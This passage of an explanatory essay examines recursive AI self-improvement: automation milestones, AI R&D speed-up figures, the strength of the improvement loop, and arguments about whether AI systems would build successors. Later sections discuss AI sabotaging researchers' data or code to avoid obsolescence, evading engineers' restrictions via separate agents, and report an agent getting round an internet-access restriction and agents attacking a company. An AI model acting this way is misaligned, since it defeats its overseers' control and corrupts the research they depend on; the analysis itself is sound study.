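The Darwin Gödel Machine made much larger gains on its own benchmark, SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Over 80 rounds, it raised its score from 20 to 50 percent by rewriting the software around its language model, such as its tools for viewing and editing files and its way of comparing several attempted solutions. It didn't alter the language model or the procedure for choosing which earlier versions to build on.

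An ordinary search for better programs would raise the score even if the system didn't get better at improving itself. To separate the two effects, the developers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's score rose too, but by less, which suggests that part of the gain came from recursion and part from ordinary search.

Hyperagents pass more of the tests than any other working system in the table, and their methods of improvement carried over from one kind of task to another. But they have the same limit as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model, which does most of the reasoning, stays fixed, as the human brain has throughout the history of technology. Yudkowsky thought this kind of protected level would limit growth. Better tools can bring out more of what the model can do, but once they have, rewriting them further will help less and less.

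To remove this limit, the loop has to include training new models. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which Clark calls the "prosaic" version of recursion. This process still needs people, while the systems that change only themselves keep their language models fixed. Yudkowsky's sealed-box experiment would be a good way to measure how strong this larger loop is. One could give a company next year's model today, with no other new knowledge, and see how much faster its research went.

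### From adequacy to supremacy

When the system and people both do part of the work, whether gains pass through one or the other is a matter of degree. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, an April 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out milestones that measure this degree by what would happen if one side stopped working.

In every major sector of the economy so far, removing all the people would stop production. Farmers would lose well over 90 percent of their yield without machines, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive. So the importance of computers to AI research doesn't show how close that research is to running without people.

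The table illustrates the milestones with invented figures for an AI company whose research normally goes at a speed of 100.

| Stage | Speed without the people | Speed without the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy: AIs can just barely keep research going | 2 | 50 |
| Parity: losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy: removing the people would help | 105 | 5 |

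Cotra had earlier defined the "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. In the table, that would be a speed of more than 75 without the people, between parity and supremacy. She calls the 25 percent arbitrary, but she thinks a different definition can easily double or triple the forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

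Full recursion becomes possible at adequacy, but on the figures in the table, the AIs would then need 50 years to do what the company does in one. A company that kept its researchers and relied on partial recursion would therefore progress much faster than one that switched to full recursion. Cotra points out that people might not notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it.

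In April 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached this point. If giant teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, she expected the agents to get badly stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she wasn't certain, because agents could already work for long periods, instruct other agents and leave them notes. She thought tens of thousands of agents might eventually advance the field a little, after years of producing mostly terrible code.

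Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and thought parity might follow a couple of years later. By then, she argued, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands, which would speed up progress so much that supremacy would arrive within another year. In the post, she gives these estimates as her best guesses, not as the results of a model. The doubts about returns and about computing power for experiments apply most strongly to the last step, from parity to supremacy.

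Supremacy is easiest to picture in chess. A person who teams up with a chess program today can draw against another program only by accepting their own program's advice on every move. The person adds expense without improving the play. In AI research, supremacy would mean that asking a human researcher to check or approve a step only slowed the work down.

Cotra applies the same three milestones to AI production, which includes making chips, building factories and generating power, for a total of six. She expects AI production to reach them later than research, because it requires many physical skills and large numbers of robots. Until AI production reaches at least adequacy, even AI systems that design their successors without any help will depend on people to make the chips those successors run on.

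## How much of the work of building AI is done by AI

No company is known to have tried the experiment behind Cotra's milestones, which would mean sending its researchers home to see whether its AI systems could carry on without them. Instead, AI companies publish figures on how much their systems already contribute. People often read these figures as progress towards recursive self-improvement, but they can measure three different quantities:

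1. The share of the work that AI does.
2. The speed-up, meaning how much faster research goes because of AI.
3. The growth of that speed-up from one generation of models to the next.

Only a speed-up that grows from one model to the next is evidence of recursion. Suppose one model does 30 percent of a company's AI research, the next does 60 percent and the one after that does 90 percent. If research goes 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI in all three cases, the share has tripled but the speed-up hasn't changed. If the speed-up rises from 1.5 to 2 and then to 3, each model helps more with building its successor than the previous model did, as Good's mechanism requires.

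*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines the third quantity more exactly. In its terms, a system produces a "recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that can achieve an equally large further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. These gains count as recursive self-improvement only if they continue from each system to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that a growing role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process.

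The condition about resources matters because developers usually train each new model with more computing power. If a new model speeds up research more than the old one did, the reason may be mostly the extra computing power rather than the old model's help in building the new one.

### Why a large share can give a small speed-up

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks has a general form, a rule from computing called Amdahl's law:

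speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster it gets. If 80 percent of the work becomes instant, p/s is zero and the speed-up for the whole job is 1/0.2, or 5. It can't be any larger because the other 20 percent still takes as long as before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
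|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Companies rarely publish p, the share of research work done by AI. They are more likely to publish AI's share of something easy to count, such as lines of code. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of researchers' time and AI writes 80 percent of the code instantly. Then p is 32 percent, and research goes at most 1.5 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes a quarter as long as writing it would have, that limit falls to 1.3 times.

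AI's share of the work can also rise because people find new things for it to do. A team that used to complete 100 tasks a week might give its AI another 400 small ones. The AI would then be doing 80 percent of the team's tasks, even though the original 100 took as long as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they did not save anyone four years of work.

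### Anthropic's code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. About seven months later, articles reported him as saying this was now true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* accepted that the articles had summarized his words fairly but doubted the claim.

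Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80 percent of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders' estimate of 90 percent or more includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The 80 percent figure is based on Anthropic's internal records, and the company cites no outside check.

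Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even if every extra line were as useful as the old ones, researchers would not be eight times as productive, because they do more than write code. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a formula for the researchers' overall speed-up, U:

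U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

β is the share of their time that coding took before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. As in Whitfill and Wu's model, σ measures how easily one thing can replace another, in this case code and the rest of a researcher's work. The formula assumes that researchers always divide their time in the best way.

When σ is 1, the formula reduces to U = g^β. Researchers then spend the same share of their time on coding as before, so an eightfold rise in code means that g is 8. They become about 1.7 times as productive if coding used to take a quarter of their time, and about 2.8 times as productive if it took half. Any σ between 0.5 and 2 gives results within about 5 percent of these, as long as g is chosen to match the eightfold rise in code.

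In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded the extra tasks that inflate a count of code. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

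METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, points out that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. This matters because Good's loop can start to work under partial recursion, long before AI can do the research without people.

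Anthropic gave a lower estimate for research as a whole in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

This is compatible with the poll even if the employees were right. If half of a project's time goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments, making the people four times as productive makes the project only 1.6 times as fast. Human review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

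### From writing code to choosing experiments

Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small research engineering task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

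Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It does not measure a speed-up of Anthropic's research or even of its real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows rapid progress at one kind of task, in which someone other than the model has set the goal and a computer can check the result.

In a larger test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap in performance between the weak model alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. In about a week, two human researchers found ways to recover 23 percent of this gap. The agents recovered 97 percent, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The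 result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic selected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude because the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The best model of November 2025 scored 51 percent. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

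In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

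By this measure Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to that of its employees.

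The index measures a share of the work, so its steep rise does not directly show how much faster the work is getting done. If Claude led 26 percent of the work and did it instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up from that part to a factor of 1.35, though Claude's help with the rest could add more. Full recursion would require the whole process to reach AL5, and nothing has reached that level yet.

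OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the direction. This claim is about the system's abilities and doesn't cover how much of OpenAI's research the system does or how much sooner that research is finished.

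OpenAI's report also charts the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, since they use them so much. But quadrupling the spending does not necessarily quadruple productivity, and part of any speed-up comes from the extra computing power that the money buys.

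### Giving agents an open question

In most of these tests, the AI has a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without one. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who had written that paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

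Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the tabular data a model receives has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra money for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the two resulting papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 means "strong accept".

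The agents' first ideas were good, and the graders recognised several as similar to their own early approaches, but the agents did worse at testing them. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had looked for would work, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap".

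AI reviewers also gave the agents plenty of criticism and noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the paper had most of the same weaknesses, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days.

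Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the design. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. These are good reasons not to generalize to all AI agents, but they hardly explain why both papers failed so clearly.

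A stronger doubt is whether AI progress depends on research of this kind. Anthropic argues that new ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this incremental work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential to accelerating AI research. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up most of the work while people still choose the questions. By Amdahl's law, the human share of the work would then limit the overall speedup, however small that share was at first.

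Incremental work can also run out of easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot, building on the common observation that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. The robot helps a lot on the first day, when it clears the lower branches in minutes, but much less on the second, unless it learns to reach higher.

METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that six models, with budgets of up to $10,000, started from a version that people had already optimised heavily and made only small contributions. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 percent of speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, mostly because so many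 ideas failed.

Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up was probably larger in good part because its starting code left far more room for improvement than the speedrun's did. But results on the speedrun vary. Kirgis and colleagues list a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect, which reported beating its own human baseline.

### How strong the loop is

None of these measurements gives the third quantity directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to calculate it. The paper defines a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone keeps progress accelerating while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. It avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. The calculation can apply to partial recursion today because, unlike the simple software model with its threshold of r = 1, it doesn't assume that AI does all the research.

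More research makes AI algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the strengths of the three links in this loop exceeds 1.

**From research to efficiency.** The paper estimates that the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, and that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments each roughly triple too. Efficiency therefore doubles about once for each doubling of research effort, so the strength of this link is 1. This strength is the returns parameter r, but with research effort now including computing power as well as people.

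The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Historical data on computing power imply a strength of about 6.5 for the link from efficiency to capability, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Nobody has measured the link from capability to research, so the paper calculates how strong it would have to be. The first two links multiply to 6.5, so the third must exceed a threshold of 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point of capability has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

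The paper compares this with reality starting in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated, their productivity has doubled twice in 16 points, or once every eight. That is a gain of 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

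At 9 percent per point, the strength of the whole loop is about 0.56. Each gain in efficiency leads, after one trip round the loop, to a further gain 0.56 times as large, then to one 0.56² times as large, and so on:

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

If the links kept these strengths, efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast with AI as without it, given the same growth in people and chips. That would be a large effect, but the pace would then stop rising, and it would fall if the companies stopped adding people and chips. The pattern is the same as with the compiler whose gains add up to 25 percent, but the effect is stronger.

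The result depends heavily on the speed-up and r, both of which are uncertain. The table shows the strength of the loop for different speed-ups over the same 16 points, using three of the earlier estimates of r. Those estimates counted only researchers as input, so combining them with the speed-ups gives rough results.

| Speed-up from AI over 16 points | r = 1 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
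| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| 8 times | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.61 |

A fourfold speed-up is probably an overestimate. It comes from employees' own estimates of their output, and according to the paper, total research effort rises by less than that because people's labour is only one of its inputs. The employees were also judging Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. If the true speed-up is below two, as Anthropic's August report suggests, the loop is well below the threshold in every column.

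But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight points made researchers only 1.3 times as productive. To reach a total of four, the last eight must have made them another 3.1 times as productive, which is about 15 percent per point, right at the threshold. According to the paper, the link from capability to research has probably strengthened in this way, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

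Spending offers another way to estimate this link. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI reflects how much its research depends on AI labour. With a share of 10 percent, doubling AI labour would raise research effort by about 7 percent. The paper also cites 2023 data implying that one point of capability has the same effect as roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. On these figures, the loop would reach the threshold only if laboratories spent between half and all of their research budgets on running AI.

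No laboratory has published how much of its work of building AI is done by AI. The paper assumes the share is still low but notes it may be rising quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI said the part of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. On the best reading of the evidence, the loop exists but is still too weak to sustain itself, and it has probably been getting stronger.

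### Spurts

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI may improve some parts of the training process much faster than others, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this could lead to a "growth spurt" that soon stalls. If two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, by Amdahl's law. Some parts also have limited room to improve. Software that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

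AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, as in making a fixed program run faster, and least with choices such as the basic design of a model. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment showed roughly this pattern of success and failure. A spurt could therefore produce models that are excellent at mathematics and optimising code but not much better at the judgement that the next stage of research would need. Chalmers's correlation obstacle would then apply to the abilities that self-improvement depends on.

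New algorithms may also need more training power to be useful. The paper gives an extreme case in which capability depends on whichever is scarcer, good algorithms or training power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, automated researchers could keep discovering better algorithms, but the models would eventually stop improving.

The most direct way to measure how much a better model speeds up AI research would be a randomised trial, which is on the paper's list of requests to AI companies. A laboratory could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, then compare their progress after a few months. This would be a practical version of Yudkowsky's sealed-box experiment. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the speedup was growing.

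## What could keep capable systems from building successors

Even if the loop could sustain itself, an intelligence explosion would happen only if people or machines used their ability to build better systems. Good skipped this step when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could" design better machines and that an explosion "would" then follow.

### Two kinds of defeater

Chalmers holds that someone who is able to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. An ability can therefore go unused for two reasons. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a lack of resources. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will to build better systems (disinclination) or a decision to stop others from building them (active prevention). Either kind could arise before human-level AI, between AI and AI+, or between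 AI+ and AI++.

Chalmers's definition of a defeater excludes limits on what designers are able to create. If human intelligence were already the highest possible, that fact would therefore refute his argument, and so would diminishing returns. If he had defined a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, both would count as defeaters and the argument would survive them. But its conclusion would then be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is nearly trivial.

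Chalmers admits that a lack of resources could count either as an obstacle to using an ability or as a lack of the ability itself. If a shortage of computing power for experiments delayed AI research for centuries, people could agree on everything that had happened and still disagree about whether his premises were true.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the likeliest, though he gives no separate argument for this. His remarks on the alternatives partly explain his view. He can't rule out a world war or a nanotechnological accident that ends technological progress, but he doubts that energy will run short early on, partly because AI+ would probably find new ways to exploit it. People, governments or AI+ systems could each decide to stop without any catastrophe. Even so, he thinks it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

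The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the commentators, thought disaster was more predictable. He argued that if we probably live in a simulation, its superintelligent creators are likely to destroy us before we can threaten them. He added that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy us first. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators. As for the other disasters, he was content with a conclusion that holds only if there are no defeaters.

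### Why almost any goal favours self-improvement

The best-known argument that machines would be willing to build successors is in AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He describes a rational agent as one with a utility function, which scores possible futures, and a set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. It chooses the action with the highest expected score. A chess program might score a future by how many games it wins. Better algorithms would let it win more games on the same hardware, so it has a reason to improve them even if no programmer thought of this. The same reasoning applies to a system that seeks money or world peace.

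Omohundro calls such a tendency a "drive", but it is only a default. A system with an explicit goal that conflicts with a drive need not follow the drive, though it then gives up the benefit of following it.

Many AI systems have no clear utility function, but Omohundro argues that self-improvement would push them towards one. A system that examined its own design would have reason to remove circular preferences. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, for example, could drive in circles forever and gain nothing. After removing every such weakness, the system would behave like his rational agent. This explains why a self-improving system might become rational, but not why a system that is not yet rational would start improving itself.

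Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (given in 2008, published in 2009) discusses the main risk, which is that a system changing itself may subtly alter its goals. A more efficient algorithm benefits the system for its entire future, but a change to its goals does lasting harm, judged by the goals it has now. Omohundro therefore expected systems to study themselves and clarify their goals before changing anything.

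He also thought it hopeless to stop them. If engineers gave a system an aversion to editing its own code, the system might build a separate agent to run the improved code, or add a layer of software on top and change that layer instead.

These tricks work only against a narrow aversion. A system that objected to the existence of anything more capable than itself, however it came about, would gain nothing from using a separate agent. On Omohundro's account, an explicit goal like that could outweigh the drive to improve. The hard part for engineers would be specifying the aversion without leaving a gap.

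### Why a system might fear its successor

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that machines would have the same reasons as people to fear more capable AI. He notes that "fear" can be a metaphor for how a goal-seeking system would act.

People worry about advanced AI for three reasons. A system can combine great ability with any goal. Almost any goal gives it reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and nobody knows how to make sure it has the goal its makers intended. Salib argues that all three still apply when the maker is an AI. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, gives its name to the resulting problem, which an AI has to solve to build more capable successors that are aligned to itself.

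If an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a separate, more capable system to collect steel, the new system may dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the new system the same goal may not help. If the goal is to maximise the paper clips that "I" make, the new system would count only its own and compete with its maker for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

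The AI could avoid creating a rival by retraining itself, but training can produce a goal that was only correlated with the reward. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. Later, in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

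A system trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. Retraining might turn it into one that values casting metal instead, which would make more paper clips but fail by the earlier version's standards. The system can't simply copy its real goal into the new version, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to read.

A machine might not build a better successor for fear that the successor would take its job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself instead. On Salib's argument, self-improvement removes the competitor but still endangers the machine's goals.

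Some improvements carry less risk. Exact copies start with the same goals, although Salib warns that they may compete if those goals refer to "me". He adds that large groups often act in ways their members did not intend. He accepts that running on faster hardware is relatively safe, but thinks it would take many physical steps that people might notice, perhaps including building a chip factory. He also thinks a great increase in speed could itself change a system's priorities. His concessions are still sizeable, because a large number of fast copies could do a lot of AI research before any of them had to risk a change of goals.

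### Weighing the gain against the danger

Omohundro and Salib agree that a goal-seeking system would want to keep its goals and that self-improvement could corrupt them. They disagree about whether the system would improve itself anyway, and Omohundro's method gives a way to compare the two sides.

Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it changes nothing. A better version would achieve 1,000 units if it kept the same goal and none if it did not. Building that version is worthwhile if the chance of keeping the goal is above 10 percent. If the better version would achieve only 110 units, the chance has to be above 91 percent. So a system could recognise that a better version might lose the goal and still build it, if the possible gain was large enough.

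A system that expects its developers to replace it has less to lose by building a better version. If it would achieve only 10 units by waiting, a chance of just over 1 percent of achieving 1,000 is enough to justify building one. The calculation is the same whether the better version is a separate successor or the same system after retraining, except that a separate successor may also attack its maker.

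A system could also move in small steps. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-competitive AI might begin by building a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust. Each step then carries little risk, but the risks accumulate. If every generation is 10 percent better and has an independent 99 percent chance of keeping the goal, the chance that the goal survives 49 generations is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61 percent. Even counting a lost goal as zero, the expected result is about 65 times the starting level, so a system that cared only about the average would take every step, while one that cared more about avoiding total failure might stop early.

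Salib predicts that AI self-improvement will pause at roughly human-level ability. He ranks three tasks from easiest to hardest: recognising the danger of an improved AI, improving AI, and making sure an improved AI has the right goals. Most people can follow the arguments for the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved the third problem. A system that could improve itself would therefore probably recognise the danger before it knew how to give its successor the right goals, and would wait.

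The pause would give people time to solve the problem first, but if the machine solved it before we did, it would align its successors to itself and not to us. The machine might also avoid the problem by changing the design. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* describes a hypothetical AI that works out how to make a much more comprehensible AI, one able to understand itself.

AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors, although the problem of goals remains unsolved. This doesn't refute Salib, because he excludes tools that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals. But the exclusion matters because in partial recursion the company decides to build the next model, and the system's preferences make a difference only if it can refuse or obstruct. Salib thinks capable systems might obstruct human researchers by corrupting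 their data, adding bugs to their code or producing misleading results. They would have a further motive, since people tend to stop running obsolete models.

### One willing system

Even if 99 out of 100 AI+ systems decline to build a more capable system, the hundredth may build one because it values more capable AI for its own sake or is mistaken about the danger. Chalmers accepts part of this reply to motivational defeaters. If the first AI+ greatly values creating still greater AI+, a singularity may well be inevitable. If a system with that value arrives later, other AI+ systems may be able to control it and block the path to AI++.

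The other systems would have to act together. Salib thinks machines might find this easier than people do. They might inspect one another's code to check whether a promise will be kept, and exact copies could partly predict each other's choices. There might also be few of them at first. But developers would keep making more, so the group would have to restrain every new system or stop the developers.

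Ben Goertzel proposed that people build an "AI Nanny", a system that would prevent further attempts to create AI+ until we understood the risks better. Chalmers objects that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time it was ready, and that a single breakaway project could ruin the plan.

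### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Rivalry also makes it hard for people to prevent successors from being built. When Chalmers discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then create it first. Salib points out that the incentives may be less bleak than in a classic arms race, where each side does better by racing whatever the others do. The situation may instead be what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each side would rather hold back if it could count on the others to do the same.

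In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The pauses that summer followed security failures. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. As the companies described them, these measures restricted model training and testing. They could delay a successor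 without stopping existing models from helping to build it.

Amodei proposed something closer to active prevention in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and, according to the news agency ANI, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can find a reason to stop, but companies would still have an incentive to race without coordination on pace.

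OpenAI's next pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. AI agents need tools to write and run experiments, so the pause as worded also covered AI research by those models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.
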